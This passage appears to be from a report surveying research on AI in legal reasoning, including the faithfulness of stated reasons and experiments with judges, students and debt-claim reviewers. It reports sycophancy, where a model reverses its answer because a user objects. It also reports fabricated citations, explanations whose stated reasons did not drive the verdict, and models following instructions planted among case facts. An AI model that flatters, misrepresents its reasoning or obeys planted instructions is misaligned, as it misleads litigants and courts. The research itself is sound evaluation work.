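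Jev was more cautious and chose a wrong holding least often, but it also rejected about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. Combining models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, the share of questions with a wrong citation fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share sent to a person for review even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

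The rates in the table are not error rates for legal advice. Demir used mostly small, cheap models, ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none, and let them reply only with the letter of an option. A chatbot that could reason longer and answer freely might say that it was unsure. But extra reasoning does not reliably help. Lou and Shin cite a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining questions they could not answer.

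Ms Reed, the invented debtor from earlier, could easily run into this problem. She might ask for a case holding that a small payment made under pressure doesn't restart the six years. If there is no such case, a model that always picks the closest match will probably offer her a real case about part payments. She would find that case in a legal database and could conclude that her defence was sound.

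### Tidy questions and real clients

The best models now do very well on standard tests of legal reasoning. The top model scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks, according to Ho and Martin. At Stanford, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI model had written each one. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, as Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*.

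The Stanford study resembles Volokh's persuasion test, since it mainly records which answer professors preferred. But the professors also marked answers they considered harmful, which comes closer to counting errors. They marked 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, and nearly 40% of one colleague's answers.

Lou and Shin argue that scores like these overstate how well AI will serve people without lawyers. Before a question goes into a legal benchmark, someone with legal training has put the relevant facts in order, removed the irrelevant ones and made the legal issue clear. Lou and Shin call this work "lawyering" and distinguish it from the legal reasoning that the benchmarks measure. A benchmark score is therefore an upper bound on performance that a lawyer using AI might approach but a person without a lawyer probably wouldn't.

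American state courts receive about twenty million civil cases a year, and about three-quarters of them involve at least one party without a lawyer. Lou and Shin cite a survey in which federal judges and court clerks complained that these litigants omit material facts or bury them in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, retired judges rated claims written by lay people lower than claims lawyers had drafted from the same facts, without knowing who had written which.

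Language models have trouble with the same kinds of text. Lou and Shin cite research in which models used a fact less reliably when it was in the middle of a long prompt than at the beginning or end. In another study they cite, models answered by filling in missing details with their own assumptions 41.1% of the time. A benchmark question about Ms Reed would list the default notice and the £20 payment with their dates. But Ms Reed herself might write several paragraphs about the lender's threatening letters and never mention the £20, because it seems too small to her to matter.

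Lay people may also build a mistaken idea of the law into their questions. When Ho and Martin asked a model to answer questions from the oral argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, one question misstated what an earlier case had held. The model treated the misstatement as correct and based its reasoning on it.

In a small test, Lou and Shin gave three OpenAI small models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law school exam questions. They then added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word. In other versions, they put sentences describing beautiful scenery around the question or scattered them through it. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed.

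This is weak evidence about current chatbots. All three models are old and small, few people mistype every fourth word, and with 100 questions a gap of a few points can be due to chance. Lou and Shin call the test a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. More importantly, neither typing errors nor scenery removes a fact from the question. A multiple-choice benchmark also gives the model no chance to ask for a missing fact. A test closer to Ms Reed's problem would leave out the £20 payment and record whether the model asked if she had paid anything since the notice.

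Lou and Shin's argument is stronger than their experiment because it doesn't depend on showing that models fail with untidy questions. They need to show only that a high benchmark score is no evidence that models succeed with them. They also point out that better legal reasoning mostly helps people who can already ask a clear question, so AI could improve on every benchmark while widening the gap between people with lawyers and people without.

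### Choosing a result from supplied law

The most impressive result for AI comes from a choice-of-law experiment that posed a clear question with a definite answer. Posner described the experiment in his 2026 lecture, and he and Shivam Saran report it in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They gave GPT-5 a task that 61 federal judges had done in an earlier study by Klerman and Spamann. The participant plays a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota deciding whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs a claim over a car accident.

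Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The design therefore tests whether participants follow the law more closely when they have less discretion. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of runs under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges did somewhat better under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

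Choosing at random between the two states would have given the right answer half the time, but this doesn't show that the judges were guessing. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did. They acknowledge that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion it allows. Judges may also bend a fixed rule for good reasons. For example, many people would want a judge to hesitate before applying the rule if a crash happened a mile inside a state whose law would leave a badly injured passenger with almost nothing, and everyone involved lived in the other state.

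According to *Silicon Formalism*, this sort of discretion "smooths away the sharper edges of the law". GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed no such discretion, and Posner and Saran leave open whether that makes the models better or worse than human judges.

That defence of the judges has limits. Some of them made plain mistakes of fact or law, as the University of Chicago Law School reported, and departing from a rule by mistake is not mercy. A judge who bends the law on purpose can also say so in the ruling, so that the parties and a higher court can judge whether the exception was fair. The judges' score of 52% does not separate mistakes from deliberate exceptions, so it cannot show how much of the gap between them and GPT-5 reflects good judgment. GPT-5's score of 100% also needs some caution, because it covers one narrow question and the earlier study may have been in the model's training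 data.

Other experiments also found that models follow rules closely. The test of sympathy for a defendant in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. It also varied whether the lower court had followed precedent, which strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models were more rigid than the people and varied less from one decision to the next.

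A model can be just as consistent where the law does not determine the answer. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions by five leading models on "efficient breach", where someone bound by a contract gets a better offer and would come out ahead even after fully compensating the other side for breaking it. Contract law sets the compensation but leaves the promisor to choose whether to break the promise. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. A person who asked only one of these two models would get firm advice, with no sign that the other would almost always recommend the opposite.

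### Finding the law and applying it

GPT-5 made no errors in *Silicon Formalism*, while its successor GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% of its citations in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the facts, the law and two possible results, and scored only which result it chose. Liu and colleagues asked for a complete legal document and supplied no authorities, so the model had to produce the name and number of each case itself. The findings do not conflict, since a model could be excellent at the first task and still poor at the second.

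In Ms Reed's case, a court could give a model sections 5 and 29 of the *Limitation Act 1980*, the judgment in *Doyle*, the default notice and her bank statement, and ask only whether the lender sued in time. The results from *Silicon Formalism* give some reason to expect a correct answer. If she instead describes her troubles to a chatbot at home and asks for a defence, the chatbot has to find those sources, identify that a payment would matter and ask her about it. Even if it applies the law perfectly, it may cite fabricated authorities. If each answer cites three authorities, each with an independent 6.57% chance of being fabricated, about 18% of answers will contain at least one fabricated authority.

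Retrieval can bring her situation closer to the court's, but only if the search finds the right law. Demir's test gave the models real holdings, and most models still chose one when none fitted. A model that follows whatever law it receives may apply an out-of-date advice page as strictly as it would apply the judgment in *Doyle*.

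## Tests of whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Even a correct explanation can be unfaithful if its stated reasons did not produce the answer. Researchers test for this by changing the law while keeping the facts the same. If the cited law produced the verdict, the verdict should change whenever the new law requires a different one.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) illustrates the method with a case in which prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The model has to say whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It should find a violation. It then gets the same facts with a question about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Reading someone's letters is not obviously torture or inhuman treatment, so the verdict should change to "no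 violation". If a model finds a violation both times, it has probably responded to the staff's misconduct rather than the article, however well it explains each verdict.

### How often the verdict changed

Sadhu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with a verdict in a fixed format.

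They changed a different kind of authority in each of four datasets. In cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they swapped one article of the Convention for another. With US Supreme Court opinions, they asked whether the case belonged to one area of law, such as criminal procedure, and then asked about another area. With ContractNLI, a set of confidentiality agreements, they asked whether the agreement contained one obligation and then asked about another. In CaseHOLD, the multiple-choice test that Demir adapted, they kept the surrounding text and all five possible holdings, and replaced only the name of the cited case with the placeholder "Doe v. Roe".

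Their main measure is verdict-swap sensitivity, the share of cases in which the verdict changes with the authority. Let *V(f, a)* be the model's verdict on facts *f* under the original authority *a*, and *V(f, b)* its verdict on the same facts under the substitute *b*. Then:

sensitivity = (cases where *V(f, a)* ≠ *V(f, b)*) ÷ (cases with a readable verdict both times)

Most of the percentages below come from about 30 cases. The CaseHOLD figures come from 24 or fewer, because the software detected a case name in only 24 of the 30 excerpts.

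| Model | Human rights (Article 8, then 3) | Supreme Court (criminal procedure, then economic activity) | Contracts | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0% | 30.0% | 48.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 60.0% | 43.3% | 8.3% |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 33.3% | 70.0% | 43.3% | 8.3% |
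| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.0% | 76.7% | not tested | not tested |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. Their verdicts changed much less often, in 30% to 76.7% of cases from the two courts and in at most 21.7% of CaseHOLD questions. With a second pair of authorities for each court, they changed in 33.3% to 65.5% of cases. Greater model size did not reliably raise this rate, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest rate on Supreme Court cases but an ordinary one on human rights cases. Legal-Δ, a model trained for legal reasoning, did no better overall, but Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from published parts, and their version may differ from the original.

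A named authority is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depended on it. The prompt required the models to name one, and they nearly always did, whether or not it affected the result. The experiment did not test how often models cite law they have not used when nobody asks for a citation.

### When the verdict should have changed

A perfect model would score below 100% in the table, because the right verdict sometimes stays the same. If a state violated neither Article 8 nor Article 3, for example, the right verdict is "no violation" both times. In the contracts, the two obligations called for different answers in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40% of the time. The models changed theirs 43.3% to 50.0% of the time, which is slightly too often.

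Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran the test again on cases where the right answers differ, so that a perfect model would change its verdict every time. The five models they tested this way changed their verdicts in 21.4% to 53.3% of the human rights cases and 33.3% to 66.7% of the Supreme Court cases. On the 12 contracts, six models changed their verdicts 50.0% to 66.7% of the time.

These rates are low, but they don't prove that the models ignored the law. When the right answers differ, a model that gives the same verdict twice gets exactly one wrong, and it may have misunderstood an article it was trying to apply. Suppose a model applies each article correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It gets both verdicts right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so its verdict changes in 68%. A model that ignored the law and picked each verdict at random would change its verdict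 in 50%. A rate near 50% is therefore poor for a competent model, but it could come from ignoring the law or from applying it badly.

The contract results allow a better comparison because they include both cases where the verdict should change and cases where it shouldn't. The published percentages imply that Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Legal-Δ each changed their verdict in 8 of the 12 agreements where the right answers differed, and in 5 of the 18 where the right answers were the same. The obligation in the question apparently affected these models' verdicts, but unreliably.

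The low rates on CaseHOLD may not be a fault. Changing a case's name does not change what the court held, and the text around the name may contain enough to identify the holding. A lawyer who relied on that text would give the same answer for "Doe v. Roe". Qwen3-8B never changed its answer and was the most accurate model on this dataset, at 83.3%. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may be redundant, and they base their argument mainly on the other three datasets.

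Some verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to law. Rewording the Article 8 question without changing its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. For two of the five models, replacing the second article with an invented authority that had no legal standing changed more verdicts than the switch to Article 3 had.

With about 30 cases per test, the results are imprecise. Qwen3-14B's rate of 31.0% on human rights cases has a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. None of the seven is a frontier model. Anyone could run the same swaps on the leading commercial models, since the test needs only their answers, but until someone does, these percentages are weak evidence about the models that lawyers mostly use.

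Sadhu and colleagues also found that the models usually gave whatever verdict an instruction planted among the facts told them to give.

### When the model settled on a verdict

Open-weight models allow a second kind of test, because researchers can inspect the calculations behind each word. At every point in a text, a language model has a hidden state, a list of numbers from which it calculates how likely each possible next word is. Sadhu and colleagues read this state at the end of each sentence to see which verdict it made more likely. For three datasets, they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no". For the human rights cases, they counted words associated with each verdict among the 200 most likely next words, and corrected for how common those words were anyway.

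A sentence gets a verdict as its label if that verdict's score is above zero and at least 1.5 times the runner-up's. Otherwise it gets no label. The commitment step is the earliest sentence from which the label stays the same to the end. In symbols, if *Lⱼ* is the label of sentence *j* and the explanation has *n* sentences, the commitment step is the smallest *t* for which *Lⱼ* = *Lₙ* for every *j* from *t* to *n*. If the last sentence has no label, the explanation has no commitment step.

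Suppose the five sentences of an explanation about the prison letters have the labels none, "no violation", "violation", "violation" and "violation". The commitment step is the third sentence. If Article 8 first appeared in the fourth, the model would have reached its verdict before naming the law that supposedly led to it.

This never happened in the experiment, but that does not rule out that the models had settled on their verdicts before writing anything. The researchers took their first reading at the end of the opening sentence, and by then the models had typically restated the question, including the name of the authority.

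They also counted how often a model named the authority again after reaching a verdict. The count was a poor guide to whether the authority mattered. On the Supreme Court cases, Qwen3-14B named the area of law again in every output, yet it had the lowest verdict-swap sensitivity of any model, at 30.0%. Llama-3.3-70B named it again in only 10% of outputs and had the highest sensitivity, at 76.7%. A reader who trusts an explanation more because it names the statute repeatedly could easily trust the wrong one.

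Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the models name the authority as a formality and then decide mostly from the facts. Their results fit that account but don't establish it. They did not attempt a more direct test, which would alter the model's internal representation of the authority partway through the explanation and see whether the verdict changed.

### Answers that change when the law does not

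Ms Reed can ask her question again without mentioning the £20 payment to see whether the payment affected the answer, but the answer might have changed even if she had repeated the question word for word.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how often models give conflicting answers to the same legal question. They summarised the facts and both sides' arguments from 500 US appeals in which the judges had split two to one, then asked each model 20 times who should win. They used identical text each time and set the models to be as predictable as possible. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The answers may have varied because the companies' computers can round numbers or order calculations slightly differently from one run to the next.

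A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In a free speech case, for example, the law allowed a restriction only if it was no broader than necessary. The answers that upheld the restriction described it as meeting this standard, and those that struck it down described it as too broad. A reader who saw only one explanation could not know that the model could argue the other side equally well. The stated reasons cannot fully account for the result in such a case, because something unrelated to law determined which reasons the reader got.

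These were hard questions on which judges had disagreed, and the models date from 2024. The rates would presumably be much lower for a question like Ms Reed's, which the statute settles.

Rewording a question can change the answer too. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) responds to Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge who had asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. The study gave 15 models 138 short insurance scenarios and asked in nine different ways whether the policy covered the loss. A model gave the same answer all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

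Current chatbots probably do better than that result suggests. The researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stage, and some of the wordings would also confuse people, such as asking whether the reader disagrees that John is not covered. GPT-4, the most developed model in the test, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Still, two differing answers out of nine would be enough for a lawyer who wanted a particular answer, since the lawyer could try different wordings and show the court only the one that worked.

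*JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of wording from ordinary variation. It covers 25 models that grade other systems' outputs on general tasks, not legal ones, and compares how consistent each model's judgements are when the same prompt is repeated and when it is reworded. Rewording reduced consistency in almost every case. Ms Reed would need both comparisons, so she could ask her question ten times with the £20 payment and ten times without it, using several wordings for each. If the chatbot answered "in time" nine times with the payment and once without it, she could reasonably conclude that the payment mattered.

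### Better advocates and the order of argument

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge who can't be persuaded has not given the parties a fair hearing, while a judge who is too easily persuaded lets the better advocate win regardless of the merits. They tested where models fall between these extremes. Their study first appeared in April 2026, and they have since extended it.

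The study used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges, including three of the four advocate models. Some set-ups used the same model and differed only in how much time it had to reason. Each judge received the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates. Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, each advocate should have won about half the time if the quality of argument made no difference.

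Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as |*m₁* − *m₂*| ÷ 2*n*, where *m₁* and *m₂* are the numbers of contests two advocates win out of *n*. This is how far the stronger advocate's win rate is above one half. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, the result is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The results were less extreme when large commercial models judged, but GPT-5.1 still won roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of these contests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 itself as judge.

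That need not be a defect, because a stronger advocate may make better legal points. Suttle and Lillis checked this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. Those advocates beat otherwise identical ones without the summary in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, so legal content seems to explain only part of the effect. Two law graduates also compared the arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1's most highly, but neither ranked GPT-4o's last, whereas the AI judges consistently did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are an unreliable standard, but the AI judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value.

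The order of the arguments should not affect the result. When Suttle and Lillis reversed it, between 11% and 58% of the results changed, with a range of 11% to 18% for the large commercial models. Some of these changes would have occurred if the same prompt had simply been run again, since the large commercial models gave their usual answer in only 89% to 97% of runs when they had the facts and no arguments. But for almost every model, reversing the order had a substantially larger effect than repetition did. No model would give the order of the arguments as a reason for its answer, so its stated reasons would omit this influence.

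An AI judge can also look independent because it cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones. This was apparently true of GPT-5-nano with its reasoning set to the minimum, which was the least affected by the quality of the advocates but changed 58% of its results when the order was reversed. In a separate test, each model decided a case without arguments and then received an argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano at the same setting changed its decision 82% of the time, compared with 17% to 19% for GPT-5.1.

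Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% to 18% of cases when it received the opposing argument in a fresh conversation, but in 55% to 66% when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. If Ms Reed objected to an answer that went against her, the chatbot might therefore change its answer because she objected, but give legal reasons for the new one.

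The study has no human comparison. Experienced judges disagreed on all 15 of its cases, and nobody has measured how often those judges would have changed sides if the advocate had been better or the arguments had come in a different order.

### Federal judges in a similar experiment

Researchers have tested whether judges' written reasons match what influenced their decisions. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international war crimes tribunal. The case files differed in whether the precedent favoured the defendant and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Only the precedent was legally relevant, and law professors predicted that it would matter more.

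The precedent had no detectable effect. The defendant's portrayal had a large one, with a 45% difference between the two defendants in how often judges upheld the decision against them. Yet in their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

This is a swap test applied to people, and as a group the judges failed it. Their written reasons discussed factors that had no measurable influence on the results and left out the portrayal, which did influence them. The finding fits the realists' claim that judges often reach a result first and find the law for it afterwards. It doesn't show that any particular judge was insincere, since each judge saw only one version of the file and may not have noticed the portrayal's effect. The precedent was also weak, and a careful judge might have had good reason to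 set it aside. With only 32 judges, a modest effect could also have gone undetected.

Later experiments support the finding about the law better than the finding about sympathy. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and again found little or no effect of precedent. *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) used the car accident case that Posner and Saran later gave to GPT-5 for *Silicon Formalism*. It found at best weak evidence that the law influenced 61 federal judges, and no evidence that sympathy did. Judges' decisions may therefore depend on the law less than their written reasons suggest, but sympathy may not be the usual explanation.

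*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the war crimes appeal. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy and not with the law, while the reverse was true of the students' decisions. The two groups also read the documents in different patterns and wrote different kinds of reasons.

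In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, which followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as the students had. They then tried to make it decide more like a judge. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote and they edited, reports that they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and even told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

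On this one appeal, GPT-4o's reasons were a better guide to its decisions than the judges' reasons were to theirs. It treated precedent as important and sympathy as irrelevant, and its decisions changed with the precedent but not with sympathy. This result is more encouraging than Sadhu and colleagues' results from smaller models, but it comes from a single case with a clear conflict between law and sympathy. It does not show that GPT-4o's reasons would be as reliable where the law is uncertain, and in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's hard appeals the same model often gave good reasons for both sides.

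The summary treats GPT-4o's strictness as a weakness because experienced judges' departures from the law may be part of good judging. That defence of departures is weaker when judges leave what actually influenced them out of their written reasons, as they did here, because the losing side then cannot challenge that influence.

A court that suspects such an influence in a model can at least test for it by changing the defendant's portrayal, keeping the rest of the file the same and running the case a hundred times. This test wouldn't work on a human judge, who would remember the first version when reading the second.

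## Experiments with judges, lawyers and the public using AI explanations

A wrong AI explanation does little harm if its reader notices the mistake and rejects it. Williams considers the rate at which people catch wrong output the most critical quantity for legal AI. Testing a model on its own cannot measure this rate, so researchers have to give people AI output that is sometimes wrong and record how they respond.

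### Accepting wrong answers and overriding right ones

Someone who reviews an AI system's answers can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by overriding a right one. If each question has only two possible answers, such as whether a debt claim is in time, those failures account for every error in the final decisions. Let *e* be the share of answers the AI gets wrong, *a* the share of those wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, and *o* the share of right answers that the reviewer overrides. Then:

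team error = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *o*

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions like Ms Reed's and gets 50 wrong (the numbers are invented). A reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 but also overrides 4% of the 950 right answers, which adds 38 errors to the 20 that remain. The total is now 58, eight more than if the court had accepted every answer without review. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. This gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to spoil.

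A judge may correct the result of a draft but leave a false citation in the written reasons. An experiment that scored only results would count that as a success.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output on a question one would have answered correctly without AI, so it also differs from the acceptance rate *a*. If nobody has told the court about Ms Reed's £20 payment, a judge who accepts a draft that omits it would probably have made the same mistake unaided. To measure over-reliance, researchers therefore need a second group who answer the same questions without AI.

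### Checking debt claims against a list

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on debt cases from Los Angeles. Defendants respond to only 6% of the debt collection cases filed in the county's Superior Court. If a defendant does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and only court staff then check the claim. They spend about four minutes on each case and have more than a dozen legal requirements to verify. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented it, such as a claim brought too late, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

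The researchers' AI system, the Default Assistant, reads the case file and recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for each requirement, with a short explanation and quotations that the user can open in the original document. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed cases either with or without the assistant. The researchers compared 204 reviews from each group against an answer key, which they built by majority vote from three independent readings of each file.

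| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
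| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were right about the requirements 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. The largest gain is in the first row, which concerns the kind of question Ms Reed has. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though that difference was not statistically significant.

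To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues looked at the questions on which the assistant's recommendation was wrong. They compared how many of these the assisted students corrected with how many the unassisted students answered correctly. If the unassisted students did better, some assisted students presumably accepted a mistake that they would have avoided on their own. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but the unassisted students still tended to get more of these questions right, by a few cases per requirement. The benefit from following correct recommendations outweighed this loss.

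The team-error formula shows that accepting the assistant's mistakes explains only part of the students' errors. Averaged over the rows of the table, the assistant erred on about 7.3% of questions and the students using it on about 6.3%. Since the students caught more than half of its mistakes, the ones they accepted can account for at most 3.7 of those 6.3 percentage points. The rest, at least two-fifths of their errors, must have come from overriding correct recommendations or running out of time.

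Students in the experiment worked under easier conditions than court staff do. They had up to ten minutes per case, and the website marked anything unfinished as "Satisfied". The published time saving implies that unassisted students took nearly six minutes over the seven requirements and assisted students just over four. The unassisted students therefore had more time than court staff do, and they also had a checklist that the court does not use as standard. They rejected more defective claims than the court had. The assistant might help a hurried court more than it helped these students. But a four-minute limit would also leave reviewers less time to check doubtful recommendations, so over-reliance could rise too. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, and the researchers are planning a year-long study in the court.

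Most of the improvement came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid claims. A debtor who never responded depends on the reviewer to catch real defects, but only 11 of the 204 reviews involved a major defect. Unassisted students rejected 73% of these and assisted students 82%, a difference of one review. Assisted students spotted 94% of claims for too much money, compared with 61% for unassisted students, but that comparison rests on 18 reviews.

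Default judgment review also suits this kind of test unusually well, because the reviewer already knows which seven questions to ask. Williams draws a similar contrast between draft judgments and the software lawyers use to find relevant documents in a lawsuit. The set of files is fixed, so lawyers can estimate what share of the relevant ones the software found. A draft judgment has no fixed list of what it should contain, so nobody can estimate what share is missing.

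### Better work from law students

Most trials with law students have graded the finished work without counting the AI errors the students caught. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

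The form of help also matters. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess, some with a one-sentence AI summary and some with AI highlighting of the text. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while the summary made no difference to time or quality. Highlighting may also be preferable because it keeps the reader in the original document, where a mistake about its contents is easier to notice, although the experiment did not test whether students noticed mistakes.

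In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) examined false content in law students' work. Vincent AI, a retrieval-based legal tool, did not increase hallucinations. The reasoning model o1-preview improved the depth of the students' analysis, and the researchers suggest that combining the two designs could help more than either alone.

A trial at the University of Minnesota asked whether students who begin a project with AI understand the law less well afterwards. Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues gave about 100 second- and third-year law students four tasks on an unfamiliar topic, restrictions that attach to personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the design:

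1. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources and combine them into a memo stating the law. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI.
2. Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Both groups had 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the law to a client's facts, again without AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

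Using AI improved students' first memos by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. It did not leave them with a weaker understanding, although the researchers had predicted it would. The students who had started with AI also wrote better second memos, according to the abstract, which Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI…* (2026) reprints.

The researchers suggest that AI gave those students a stronger foundation for their own reasoning. Another possible explanation is that they had better notes, since students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and the AI group's first memos were much better. For the closed-book test, where nobody had notes, the only result given in the abstract is that AI did no harm. Time may also have mattered. In a discussion on Leiter Reports (2026), a commenter pointed out that the students without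 AI took an average of 70 of their 75 minutes, compared with 61 for the AI group, and may have had to rush their reading. One of the researchers agreed that the task covered both reading and writing, and said the team could not tell how students had divided the time.

The final task comes closest to testing whether people reject bad AI suggestions. Students with weak memos improved them with Gemini, while students with strong memos tended to make theirs worse. That looks like over-reliance, but the best memos would tend to score lower in a second round of marking even if the revisions had done no harm, because a very high mark is usually partly luck. No group revised without AI, so the trial cannot separate this effect from the effect of bad advice. The 20-minute limit may also have left students little time to judge each suggestion.

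### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

The largest experiment with working judges covered about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built a chatbot called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes for passages related to a judge's question, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups:

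| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work and verify its answers |
| General training | 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the chatbot. Those who received it submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who had the chatbot but took only the general course.

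Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. In a district where about 20% of judges had received the targeted training early, the median share, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Pakistan publishes case numbers by district and not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared how case numbers changed in districts with more and fewer judges trained in March 2024, rather than comparing the three groups directly. They had one year of figures after that training began.

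The increase is surprisingly large for the amount of recorded use. If a fifth of the judges produced all of a 6.3% rise, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases on average. Yet trained judges sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, while the average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month. The logs may not capture all of their AI use, since trained judges also reported using generative AI more often in general. A second year of figures would make the estimate much more credible.

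To check whether faster rulings were worse, the researchers looked at appeals and found no sign of a surge. The number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, by less than 1% of the average rate, but the fall was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections.

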